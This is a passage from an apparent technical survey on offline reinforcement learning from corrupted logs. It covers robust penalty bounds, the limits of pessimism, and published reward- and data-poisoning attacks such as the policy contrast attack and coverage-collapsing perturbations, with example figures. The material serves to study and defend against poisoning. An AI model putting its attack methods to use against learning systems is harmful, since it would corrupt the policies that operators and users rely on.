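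However, the exponential factor can be very large, because L can be as large as √H. With L = √H, H = 10, δ = 1% and ε = 0.01%, the factor is about 21,000. If d is also 100, the worst-case error from estimating rewards is about 660 times the error from value iteration, ignoring constants.

Large differences in reward are hard to measure from choices between two options, which helps to explain this factor. If one run is better by 4 points, people prefer it 98.2% of the time, and if it is better by 5, they prefer it 99.3% of the time. An adversary can therefore shift the apparent difference by a point by changing about 1% of the labels for such a pair. For two runs of nearly equal quality, the same shift would require changing about 23% of the labels.

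Other work on preference logs often considers weaker attacks or gives no guarantee for the final policy. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) describes one earlier method that handles corrupted labels but gives a guarantee only for the estimated rewards. A small average error in these estimates doesn't by itself ensure a good policy, because the policy may favor actions whose rewards are overestimated.

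The 2026 paper by Nika and colleagues extends the problem to several agents, each with its own preferences. For example, if two delivery robots shared a narrow path, each comparison would have one label per robot. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures failure by adding up how much each agent could gain from such a change.

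Under full coverage, this gap is also nearly proportional to ε, but the bound grows with the number of agents and contains a factor of e^H. That factor is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20.

Full coverage is also a stronger requirement for preference logs than for logged rewards, because a comparison gives information only about the differences between two trajectories. If both trajectories in every pair wait at B for the same number of steps, the labels don't show what waiting there is worth, however many records of B the log contains. Nika and colleagues therefore require coverage of these differences as well as of the individual steps. Their algorithm also has to evaluate every joint policy, which they acknowledge is computationally intractable.

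## Logs that cover only part of the task

The upper bounds proportional to ε require full coverage, which few logs have. The delivery robot's operators followed a few good routes and left most other state-action pairs untried. A learner can still do well with such a log if it avoids actions the log doesn't cover. Corruption makes this harder, because forged records can make an untried action look as if it had been tried.

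### Why thin coverage calls for pessimism

Thin coverage can mislead a learner even when every record is genuine. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first has an average reward of 1 and the second an average of 0, and each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the log has 9,999 records of the first option and one of the second. The recorded average for the first will be very close to 1, but the single reward for the second exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. In those cases, a learner that picks the option with the higher recorded average picks the wrong one. Adding more records of only the first option doesn't help.

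The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average before comparing them:

√(2 log(4A/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of records of the option, A is the number of options, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With two options and δ = 1%, the penalty is 3.66 for the option with one record and 0.04 for the other. The single reward now misleads the learner only if it exceeds about 4.6, which happens in about two of every million logs.

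In longer tasks, an overestimate also spreads to earlier steps. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that the policy may then leave a good route even though the log covers that route well. Pessimistic value iteration therefore subtracts a penalty at every step of the backward pass, which lowers the estimated value of any route that leads to places the log covers poorly.

Because pessimism needs coverage of only one policy, Zhang and colleagues use a measure tied to that policy, the relative condition number:

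κ = max over w of (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣw)

Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the distribution that produced the clean log, and Σ̃ is the same average over the steps of the comparison policy. In a table, κ is the largest ratio between a pair's share of the policy's steps and its share of the log. If the policy spends 20% of its steps waiting at point B and 10% of the log's records are of waiting there, κ is at least 2. If the policy ever visits a pair that is missing from the log, κ is infinite. Pairs that the policy never visits don't affect κ, so κ can be 2 even when ξ, the measure of full coverage, is zero.

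### A penalty that allows for forged records

A penalty sized for clean data is too small for a corrupted log. Suppose that 10,000 of a million records come from one state-action pair, and that rewards are 0 or 1. The formula above gives a penalty of 0.04. An adversary who controls 0.1% of the log can change 1,000 of those records, raising that pair's average reward by 0.1. As the log grows, the penalty shrinks but the possible shift does not. The adversary can also forge states and actions, so a pair that no operator ever tried may appear 1,000 times.

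Zhang and colleagues add a part to the penalty that doesn't shrink. Leaving out constants, random noise in the rewards and terms that vanish as the log grows, their penalty is

Γ(s, a) = (H + 2H√d) · √ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the corrupted log, plus ε in every direction. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the adversary can raise or lower the average in any direction by at most about ε. Adding ε keeps Λ from understating the clean log's coverage, even if the adversary removed genuine records. Λ may then overstate that coverage by up to 2ε, and the term 2H√d compensates for this.

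In the tabular setting, this penalty grows like H√(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the records. An earlier method for learners that collect their own data uses a penalty of Hε/ν, which is close to the largest shift an adversary can cause. The table compares the two penalties at a contamination level of 0.1%.

| Pair's share of the log | Penalty Hε/ν | Penalty H√(ε/ν) |
|---|---|---|
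| 10% | 1% of H | 10% of H |
| 1% | 10% of H | 32% of H |
| 0.1% | 100% of H | 100% of H |

The square-root penalty is therefore larger than necessary for well-covered pairs. Zhang and colleagues use it because the linear penalty can become enormous when pairs share features. In a simulation of a million records with three features and 1% contamination, they gradually reduced coverage of one direction. The linear penalty stayed close to the largest possible error while coverage was good, but rose far above it as coverage fell. The square-root penalty was looser at first but stayed bounded, and they conclude that neither penalty is tight.

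### What the bound guarantees

With this penalty and noiseless rewards, the part of the suboptimality gap that remains with unlimited data is at most of the order of

(H² + H²√d) · √(dκε)

The algorithm doesn't use κ, so the bound holds for every comparison policy at once. A user can apply the bound to an excellent policy that the log covers poorly, or to a slightly worse one that it covers well.

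For d = 100, H = 10 and κ = 2, the bound is 1,100 · √(200ε), ignoring constants. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 4 in 10 million, or one forged record in 2.4 million. In a log of 10,000 records, one forged record makes the bound 156.

This threshold is a limit of the proof, not a measured breakdown point. The calculation doesn't describe an attack that would cause such a loss. At the same contamination level, the dHε lower bound is only 0.0004.

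A rough calculation for a plain table also suggests that the true limit is much higher. The comparison policy spends at most a share κν of its steps at a pair that makes up a share ν of the log. With the linear penalty Hε/ν, each pair then adds at most Hκε to the loss per step. Over d pairs and H steps, the loss is of order H²dκε, which stays below 10 up to a contamination level of about 0.05%, or about 1,200 times the threshold from the square-root bound. Zhang and colleagues list the √ε rate as a weakness and expect that improving it will require a new penalty.

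### When the contamination level is unknown

The penalty contains ε, so the learner must know the contamination level or a good upper limit for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can handle corrupted logs without this knowledge and also succeed on every clean log.

Suppose the robot makes one choice per run, between a shortcut and a main road. In a log of 10,000 runs, it took the shortcut 100 times and delivered the parcel every time. It took the main road in the other 9,900 and delivered half the parcels. If the log is clean, the shortcut is the better choice. But even if the shortcut never works, an adversary who controls 1% of the log could have produced the same records by changing the reward in all 100 shortcut runs from 0 to 1.

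A learner that succeeds on every clean log must choose the shortcut once the log is large enough, and in the second world it then loses half a parcel per run. A learner that avoids the shortcut loses just as much in the first world. More data doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary can change grows with the log.

The theorem covers every contamination level up to one half. If an algorithm's loss shrinks to zero on all clean logs, there is a task in which an adversary can make its loss at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. The adversary may fail because the number of records from the shortcut is random and may be more than it can change.

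The learner can use ε to judge how much doubt is reasonable, though not to determine which world is real. If the user sets ε to 1%, the penalty for the shortcut is large enough that the robot takes the main road, and it still loses half a parcel per run if the log was clean. This loss is consistent with the bound, because κ is 100 for a policy that takes the shortcut, so κε = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Setting ε too low leaves the robot open to attack, but a user who sets it too high gives up good options that operators rarely tried.

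With good coverage, the learner doesn't need to be given ε. Suppose half the records came from the shortcut. An adversary who controlled 1% of the log could then change at most 2% of the shortcut's records, shifting their average by at most 0.02. A learner that chose the higher average would lose at most 0.02, whether or not anyone had tampered with the log. This is why the full-coverage algorithm of Zhang and colleagues works without a penalty or a value for ε.

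The original example also has full coverage in a narrow sense, since the log contains both roads. But ξ is only 1%, the same as ε, so the full-coverage bound of H³ε/ξ is uninformative. The danger depends on whether the adversary can control all the data about some option. If the robot could still drive, it would try the shortcut a few times, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Weighting records by uncertainty

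Ye and colleagues obtain a loss proportional to the amount of corruption by changing the regression as well as the penalty. In ordinary least squares, corruption with a cumulative budget of ζ can add an amount of order ζ to the sum of squared errors. The learner's margin of error then grows like √ζ. To avoid this, they divide each record's squared error by

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

Here uᵢ is the uncertainty at record i, and α is a constant that the user sets. The uncertainty measures how much two value functions can disagree about record i while nearly agreeing on the rest of the log. It is high for records from rarely visited places. With these weights, the margin of error grows like αζ instead of √ζ, and a small enough α cancels the effect of the corruption.

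The uncertainties themselves depend on the weights, so the algorithm has to find both together:

1. Set every σᵢ² to 1.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each record with the current weights.
3. Update every σᵢ² and repeat until none of them more than doubles in a round.

The weights depend only on the logged states and actions, not on the rewards, so a genuine record of a rarely logged state and action gets as little weight as a forged one.

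In a table, each record of a pair with n records gets a final weight of about α²n, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, records keep their full weight if their pair has at least 100 records, and get a weight of 1/4 if it has 25. Because the weights within a pair are equal, they don't change its average, but they make the 25 records count as about six when the algorithm computes the penalty. The part of the penalty that allows for corruption becomes ζ/n, which is exactly how far a budget of ζ could shift the average of n records. When pairs share features, the weights also change the estimates, because a record from a rarely visited pair has less influence on the estimates for other pairs.

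The best α is inversely proportional to ζ, so setting it requires knowing ζ. Ye and colleagues leave the case of an unknown budget open. They suggest setting α to the order of 1/√n, where n now stands for the number of trajectories, because in online learning this choice tolerates a budget of up to order √n. In their experiments, they tuned α by hand for a neural-network version, whose average score on corrupted benchmarks was roughly double that of a comparable method. A learner with only a log can't use trial runs to tune α.

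Their general bound has a corruption term of order ζC/n, where C measures how uncertain the weighted log is about the steps of the optimal policy. This requires coverage of only one policy, but C still contains the weights, which depend on the budget. To remove them, Ye and colleagues assume a well-explored log. For linear tasks, this means that ξ is of order 1/d, the largest value possible. The corruption term is then of order

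ζd/n

With d = 100, a budget of 100 and 100,000 trajectories, this is 0.1, where a run's total reward is at most 1.

In a plain table, the weights cancel out of C, so C is at most κd. The loss is therefore proportional to ζ even if the log covers only the optimal policy, which agrees with the rough calculation for the linear penalty. With shared features, the weights don't cancel, and the proof needs the stronger assumption.

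### Why the two rates differ

Ye and colleagues call the √ε bound suboptimal, but their ζd/n bound applies to a different kind of log. The table compares the ζd/n bound with the two bounds of Zhang and colleagues, ignoring all constants. It uses d = 100 and H = 10, with κ = 2 for partial coverage and ξ = 1/100 for full coverage.

| | Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | Ye and colleagues |
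|---|---|---|---|
| The log must cover | Every direction | One comparison policy | Every direction, about equally |
| The adversary can change | Whole records, after collection | Whole records, after collection | Rewards and next states, during collection |
| The learner must know | Neither ε nor ξ | ε | ζ |
| Largest possible loss | H | H | 1 |
| Corruption term | H³ε/ξ | (H² + H²√d)√(dκε) | dζ/n |
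| Informative for ε below | 0.01% | 0.00004% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the conversion ζ = nHε. With 10 steps per trajectory, ζ/n is ten times ε, so a budget of 0.01 per trajectory corresponds to a contamination level of 0.1%.

Most of the difference comes from coverage. Within the work of Zhang and colleagues, moving from partial to full coverage raises the threshold by a factor of about 240. The remaining factor of 10, between their full-coverage bound and that of Ye and colleagues, comes from the horizon.

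The square root comes from the regression step. Without full coverage, robust regression limits only the average squared error over the log. An adversary can take over a pair that supplies a share ε of the records and make its estimate completely wrong, so this average can't be guaranteed to be smaller than order ε, and its square root, the typical size of an error, is of order √ε. If ξ is well above ε, the adversary cannot take over any direction, and the regression can limit the error in every direction to order ε/ξ.

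Other work shows the same pattern. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies learners that first estimate the rules of the task and then plan with them. Its upper bound is also proportional to the corruption budget and matches its lower bound up to a factor of H, but it again requires full coverage. When several agents learn from preference data, the nearly linear rate of Nika and colleagues becomes √ε if the log covers only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it.

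For a single agent with preference data, Mandal and colleagues' first method achieves a rate of ε^(1/4) under partial coverage. It uses an existing robust learner to estimate the value of the best policy for each possible reward function, then approximates a gradient from these imprecise estimates. Their second method computes an approximate gradient directly and reaches √ε, under a different coverage assumption. At a contamination level of 0.01%, ε^(1/4) is 0.1 and √ε is 0.01.

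### Too much pessimism when few features matter

Partial coverage causes another difficulty when a task has thousands of features but only a few matter. Tran and colleagues could use robust value iteration without a penalty when coverage was full, but they need pessimism when it is partial, and the usual penalty for each state-action pair becomes too large.

Suppose the robot's camera supplies 10,000 features, of which five matter, and each feature is present in a random 1% of the records. The true value function and its estimate may each use five features, so their difference can involve up to ten. If the learner knew which ten, it would rarely need a large penalty, because none of them would be present in about 90% of states. But it doesn't know, and almost every state has about 100 features present. The penalty has to allow for the worst ten of these, so the learner treats every state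 as risky, even on a route that the log covers well. In this example, the typical penalty is about ten times as large as it would be if the learner knew which features to consider.

Value iteration needs a penalty at every state-action pair because it chooses the policy after estimating the values. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, which favors overestimated actions, so the algorithm must prevent overestimates at every pair to be safe.

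Tran and colleagues reverse the order with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the algorithm, the actor, proposes a policy and another, the critic, evaluates it. It repeats three steps:

1. The actor fixes a policy.
2. The critic looks for value functions that use at most s features, where s is the number that matter, and that stay close to a robust fit of the log. Among these, it picks the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of the task.
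3. The actor makes actions with higher estimated values more likely.

The critic has to be pessimistic only about the starting value of a policy that is already fixed. It may overestimate the values of some state-action pairs as long as it doesn't overestimate that starting value. Che describes the same two forms of pessimism for clean data, one that penalizes each pair and one that uses the lowest plausible value of a policy.

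With enough data, the remaining gap is of order

H³√(κsε)

where ε is the share of corrupted trajectories and κ now considers only directions that involve at most 2s features. For H = 10, s = 5 and κ = 2, this is informative below a contamination level of 0.001%. For features on this scale, Tran and colleagues put the older bound at order H³√(dκε), which with 10,000 features is informative only below 5 in a billion. However, at a contamination level of 0.001% the new result needs about 50 billion trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. On clean data, the gap shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the number of trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

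Computation is also a serious obstacle, because the regression method behind this bound has to search for the best small set of features, and there are about 800 quadrillion ways to choose 5 from 10,000. A faster regression method changes the rate from √ε to ε^(1/4), which in the same example lowers the threshold to about one trajectory in 10 billion. Even with the faster method, the limit on how many features the critic can use makes the critic's search hard. Dropping that limit would replace s with d in the bound and make it about 45 times as large. Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to solve the critic's problem in general, and they suspect one will require further assumptions about the log.

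Their result shows that the standard penalty becomes too large to give a useful guarantee on such tasks, but it leaves open whether another form of value iteration could succeed.

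## Whether staying close to the data protects the learner

Pessimistic learners that make no allowance for corruption can do surprisingly well even when trained on false rewards. They avoid behavior missing from the log, so false rewards mostly change which of the logged behaviors they prefer. An adversary can exploit the same caution by making a poor logged behavior look best, or by forging records that make a dangerous action look familiar.

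### Good policies from false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard logs and trained existing learners on the altered logs. The false rewards were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The logs came from D4RL, a benchmark of records from simulated robots, and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

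One log came from a mediocre policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, a policy that simply imitated the log scored 53.3. ATAC, a provably pessimistic learner, scored 84.8 when trained on the true rewards and 91.5 when trained on reversed ones. The true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, so the reversed reward penalizes staying up. The policy trained on reversed rewards still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 for the policy trained on true rewards and 457 in the log.

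Li and colleagues explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect solves a constrained problem:

maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here V_r̃(π) is the policy's value under the false reward r̃. The cost c is 1 for every state-action pair outside the log's support and 0 inside it, so under the constraint the policy must never leave the support. The proof considers all reward functions that match the log where it has data and can be very low elsewhere. Under each of them, a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy the log covers. One of these functions is the false reward minus a large penalty for every step outside the support, and a policy that does well under that function will rarely leave the support. Greater pessimism means a larger penalty.

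Whether this leads to good behavior depends on a property of the log that Li and colleagues call positive data bias. They consider every policy that solves the constrained problem for some reward in a given class of false rewards. If each of these policies loses at most ε compared with the best possible policy, the log is 1/ε-positively biased. The full definition also covers policies that solve the problem approximately. Suppose every policy that keeps to the delivery robot's logged behavior delivers at least 85% of parcels, and the best possible policy delivers 90%. Then ε is at most 0.05 and the bias is at least 20, whatever the rewards in the log. A log made by an optimal policy has infinite bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the support.

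If the log covers an optimal policy, a pessimistic learner can succeed with either correct rewards or a strong positive bias. This is consistent with the ceiling of one half, because only the rewards are false, and the genuine states, actions and run lengths still contain information about which behavior is good.

### How short runs reveal failure

Li and colleagues illustrate the theory with a 5-by-5 grid where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. A run ends if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until time runs out. The log contains 100 identical optimal runs and 400 identical runs that touch the lava.

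The clone takes the most common action in each state, so it follows the 400 bad runs into the lava and earns −1.19. A pessimistic version of value iteration earns 0.92, the best possible result, whether the rewards are true, zero, random or reversed.

When every reward is zero, the algorithm gives a value of 0 to any run that lasts all 20 steps and a low starting value, such as −1, to any state that has no records at a given step. A run that touches the lava stops there, so the log contains no next action and the value stays at −1. Working backward, the algorithm calculates that moves toward the lava lead to −1 and moves toward the key lead to 0. It doesn't need the usual penalty for small counts, because the same move from the same state in this grid always has the same result.

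The clone failed although each of its moves toward the lava was in the log. Pessimistic value iteration succeeded because it accounted for where those moves led. It also depended on the bad runs ending early. If the log had recorded them for all 20 steps, zero rewards would have made the lava look as good as the key.

In Meta-World, Li and colleagues created a similar difference by marking each success as the end of a run, which the learner treats as a state it can stay in forever, and cutting off failed runs after 500 steps. In a peg-insertion task, a clone succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 83–92% with the three kinds of false reward. The original environment doesn't mark successes this way, and they say its data generally have no positive bias.

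### When the protection fails

The table shows ATAC's scores on four D4RL logs. A "medium" log comes from one mediocre policy, a "medium-replay" log from the many versions of a policy during its training, and a "medium-expert" log from a mediocre policy and an expert.

| Log | Plain clone | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
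| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper and Walker2d runs end when the robot falls, so in most of their logs the longer runs are the better ones. HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate which are better. With reversed rewards, ATAC scored 41.0 on the mixed HalfCheetah log. The mediocre policy's log averages 40.7, so ATAC seems to have imitated the worse of the two policies.

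Broader coverage can make false rewards more harmful. ATAC learned a better Hopper policy from the replay log than from the medium log when the rewards were true (101.5 against 84.8), but a much worse one when they were reversed (48.1 against 91.5), because the replay log contains more ways to stay upright while moving badly. Li and colleagues conclude that a varied log can be a disadvantage when good rewards are unavailable, contrary to the common advice to collect the most exploratory data possible.

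The good results also depended on two choices the researchers made. For Hopper and Walker2d, they removed the records of falls before training on false rewards, because otherwise a policy could stay within the support by falling. Removing these records gave the learner correct information about failure even though the rewards were false. The researchers also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each log and each kind of reward by measuring policies' true reward in the simulator, which a user with only a corrupted log can't do.

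Removing the falls also affects the comparison between learners. CQL, a method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log, scored 81.4 on the medium log for Walker2d with true rewards and 1.2 to 14.5 with false ones. It scored 2.1 with true rewards when the falls were missing. The missing records therefore explain its low scores at least as well as the false rewards do.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea for safety. They deleted every record of an unsafe step and relied on pessimism to keep the policy away from the deleted steps. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized method on each task. On the four tasks that involve circling, its safety cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. These preliminary results, from three random seeds, suggest that deleting unsafe records is a reasonable first step but does not guarantee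 a safe policy.

Bias in a log can also work against the user. If the operators never served one part of the campus, a pessimistic robot is unlikely to serve it either, even if someone corrects the rewards.

### Making a poor logged policy look best

A learner that stays close to the log is easier to predict. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) assume that any effective learner will find a policy that looks nearly as good as any the log supports. An adversary who can alter only rewards then has to make one poor policy that the log supports look better than every good one. Their policy contrast attack raises the rewards for actions typical of a poor policy and lowers them for actions typical of good ones. The adversary needs access to the whole log but doesn't need to know which learner will use it.

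Random changes are much less efficient. If a random 30% of the rewards have their signs reversed, a reward of r becomes 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r on average. Every policy's apparent value shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy still looks best, although the differences between policies are smaller and noisier.

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 runs on each of two routes, with 70 parcels delivered on the first and 40 on the second. Switching 30% of all results at random changes about 60 of them. The log then shows about 58 and 46 deliveries, so the first route still looks better. Targeted changes to 31 results can make the second route look better, but the delivery rate falls by at most 30 percentage points, because the second route still delivers 40% of parcels. The worst supported policy sets this limit, and positive data bias measures how bad that policy can be.

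Xu and colleagues limited both the largest change to any one reward and the sum of all changes. They set each limit to the amount needed to reverse a random 30% of the rewards, so the changes could total about 60% of the sum of the rewards' absolute values. They tested three learners on D4RL logs: CQL; TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to value learning; and IQL, which avoids evaluating actions that aren't in the log. The last column shows the results of reversing every reward, which takes more than three times the total change allowed under the limit.

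| Log and learner | True rewards | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
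| Hopper, medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 488.4 | 414.3 | 331.4 | 99.3 |

The policy contrast attack reduced the total score by 32%, and random reversal reduced it by 15%. Most of the loss from random reversal came from the last log, where it did slightly more damage than the policy contrast attack. On the other five logs, the policy contrast attack reduced the score by 25% and random reversal by 3.5%. A learner that tolerates random errors in 30% of its rewards may therefore be much more vulnerable to deliberate changes of the same total size.

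Even the policy contrast attack doesn't always do the most damage. On the HalfCheetah replay log, IQL scored 1.7 under an older attack that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning, and 37.8 under their own.

The Walker2d medium log, the only one from a single policy, still gave a score of 67.7 with every reward reversed, as positive data bias would predict. On Hopper's medium-expert log, however, TD3+BC dropped to 16.9, whereas ATAC had scored 90.4 with reversed rewards in tests by Li and colleagues. Besides the difference in learners, falls by the robot may explain this gap. If the log includes them, a learner that stays close to the data can still learn to fall, which ends the run before more negative rewards accumulate.

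Xu and colleagues also compared four learners on Hopper's medium-expert log under the same attack. AWAC, which clones logged actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated values, performed much better than CQL, TD3+BC and ReBRAC. The comparison used only one log, so it is weak evidence for weighted cloning in general.

Some tasks are hard to subvert even when the learner is a standard one with no special protection. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that determine exactly when an adversary with a limited budget can induce a chosen policy in a linear decision process. In tasks that fail these conditions, an attack on the rewards requires a high budget. An attack's effect also depends on how the adversary distributes the budget. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*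 (2025) identifies rigid limits on each record as a weakness of earlier attacks and uses one budget for the whole log instead.

### Forged and missing support

If the adversary can forge whole records, pessimism may no longer distinguish well-recorded choices from rarely tried ones. Suppose the delivery robot makes one choice per run and subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from the average reward of a route with n records. In a log of 10,000 runs, nearly all took the main road, where the robot delivered 80% of parcels, so the road's estimate after the penalty is 0.79. Four runs went through an alley, and all failed.

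| Log | Records of the alley | Average reward | Penalty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Four rewards changed to 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 96 road records replaced by forged successes in the alley | 100 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

A learner without a penalty would choose the alley in both corrupted logs. The pessimistic learner resists the false rewards because four records are too few to outweigh the penalty. The forged runs make up less than 1% of the log, but they still subvert the pessimistic learner because they also reduce the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1.

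Doubling the penalty would stop this attack, since the alley's estimate would fall to 0.76 and the road's to 0.78. But 396 forged runs would raise the alley's estimate to 0.89. This is why the corruption-robust penalty of Zhang and colleagues has a part that doesn't shrink as the log grows.

An adversary can also remove records of a good route, and pessimism can then create a weakness that an ordinary learner doesn't have. Suppose a shortcut has 100 genuine records and a success rate of 95%. A penalty of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 0.85, and the pessimistic robot still takes it. If someone replaces 75 of those records with ordinary runs on the main road, the penalty doubles to 0.2 and the estimate falls to about 0.75. The robot then takes the main road, and its success rate drops by 15 percentage points. A learner without a penalty would still take the shortcut. The adversary changed 0.75%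 of the log without misrepresenting how well any route works.

In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on rare behavior. They altered states and actions by up to 5% so that the rarest short sequences in a log resembled common ones. Changing 1% of the data reduced the average reward by 83% over four learners and four tasks, including a driving simulator. It fell by 90% when the adversary could use a trained policy's internal features to group similar records. An anomaly detector could not reliably find the altered records.

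Pessimism didn't help, but it doesn't seem to have caused the damage. CQL and plain behavior cloning each lost an average of 82% in the first of these tests. Zhou and colleagues explain the effect with a bound on errors in estimated values. If the learned policy is up to C times as likely as the policy that produced the log to choose a given action, it can be up to C⁵ times as likely to produce a given five-step sequence, or 32 times when C is 2.

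But that is only an upper limit, and a clone doesn't estimate values. The attack also did more harm than deleting the same rare sequences did, so missing support can't be the whole explanation. It remains unclear why such small changes to so few records were so destructive.

### Which part of the record is wrong

The learners use different parts of a record. The table compares a plain clone, a pessimistic learner and a value learner without a penalty, assuming someone changes only one element of the record.

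| False element | Plain cloning | Pessimistic value learning | Value learning without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No effect | May prefer the worst supported policy | May also prefer an untried action |
| Action | Copies the false action | Credits the result to the wrong action and treats that action as tried | Credits the result to the wrong action |
| State | Learns an action for the wrong place | Learns a value for the wrong place and treats that place as familiar | Learns a value for the wrong place |
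| Next state | No effect | May avoid a good action or trust a bad one | Misjudges where the action leads |

False next states leave a clone unaffected only if the adversary doesn't also change the following record. In many logs, that record repeats the next state as its own state, and changing it there would affect the clone too.

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023), random noise in 30% of the records reduced a clone's performance by only 0.4% on average. That average covers corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states, but cloning doesn't use rewards or next states. If all four count equally, the average loss from false states and actions was therefore about 0.8%. As in the tests of Robust Behavior Cloning, these errors were random, not consistent. Two advanced pessimistic learners, EDAC and MSG, were vulnerable, especially to false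 states and next states.

One reason may be that pessimism magnifies false next states. Suppose a good route delivers 95% of parcels and another delivers 80%. At a junction on the good route, an adversary changes 1% of the next states to a place that appears nowhere else in the log. If the learner gives unknown places a value of −K, its estimate for the good route becomes

0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01K

The estimate is 0.93 with K = 1, and the robot keeps to the good route, but with K = 20 the estimate drops to 0.74 and the robot switches to the worse one. A large K also keeps a learner within the support when the rewards are false, so protection against false rewards can increase the harm from false next states.

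*CS-GBA* (2026) notes that pessimistic learners can filter out crude poisoning but implicitly assume that the log has not been tampered with. Pandian and Baheri likewise say that such methods are not designed for poisoned data.

### How strong the pessimism should be

Too much pessimism is harmful if most of the logged behavior is poor. Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, studies this for a family of learners that includes AWAC and IQL. In theory, their policy is

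π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)

where π_β(a | s) is the share of records with action a, A(s, a) is the action's estimated advantage over the average logged action, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. A very large λ gives plain cloning, and a very small one gives the action with the highest estimated advantage.

Suppose a state has two actions and one is better by 1 point. The table shows how often the policy takes the better action in two opposite situations.

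| Strength of the constraint, λ | Good action in 10% of records, correct rewards | Good action in 90% of records, reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

A weak constraint works well in the first situation and badly in the second, and the opposite is true of a strong one. The learner can't tell from the log which situation it is in, because the two logs look the same if the actions are relabeled. In both, the action that appears in 10% of the records has the higher rewards.

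The poor records, which Hu calls "corruption", are accurate accounts of bad choices. Hu samples them less often during training and replaces squared loss with functions that give less influence to distant actions. Both changes improved results on D4RL. The sampling method relies on estimated advantages, so false rewards could cause it to discard the good records.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary only the strength of pessimism on a corrupted log, but the settings that Li and colleagues published provide some indirect evidence. For each of 15 D4RL logs, they chose the best of four levels of pessimism for ATAC and for PSPI, a similar learner. The best level was higher with reversed rewards than with true ones for 21 of the 30 pairs of log and learner, the same for 8, and lower for 1. Each choice depended on only two random seeds, but the pattern is clear enough to suggest that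 stronger pessimism helps when the rewards are false.

Strong pessimism is therefore best justified when the rewards are doubtful, the states and actions are reliable, and almost all the logged behavior is acceptable. When the rewards are reliable and most of the behavior is poor, weaker pessimism makes more sense. If an adversary can forge whole records, neither is safe without a bound on the number of false records or an independent check of what the operators did.

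Li and colleagues also suggest measuring how much protection a log provides by training the same learner on deliberately false rewards and testing how well the resulting policies perform. The test shows how much of a good score comes from the rewards and how much from the choice of what to record. It requires a simulator or trial runs, and it doesn't show whether the states and actions are genuine.

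## Measured tolerance of deep offline reinforcement learning

Most guarantees for offline reinforcement learning are informative only when far fewer than 1% of the records are false. Experiments with neural networks usually corrupt 30% of the records, and some learners still produce good policies. These results are compatible because the experiments mostly limit the size of each false value and scatter the false records at random, while a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

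### One false element at a time

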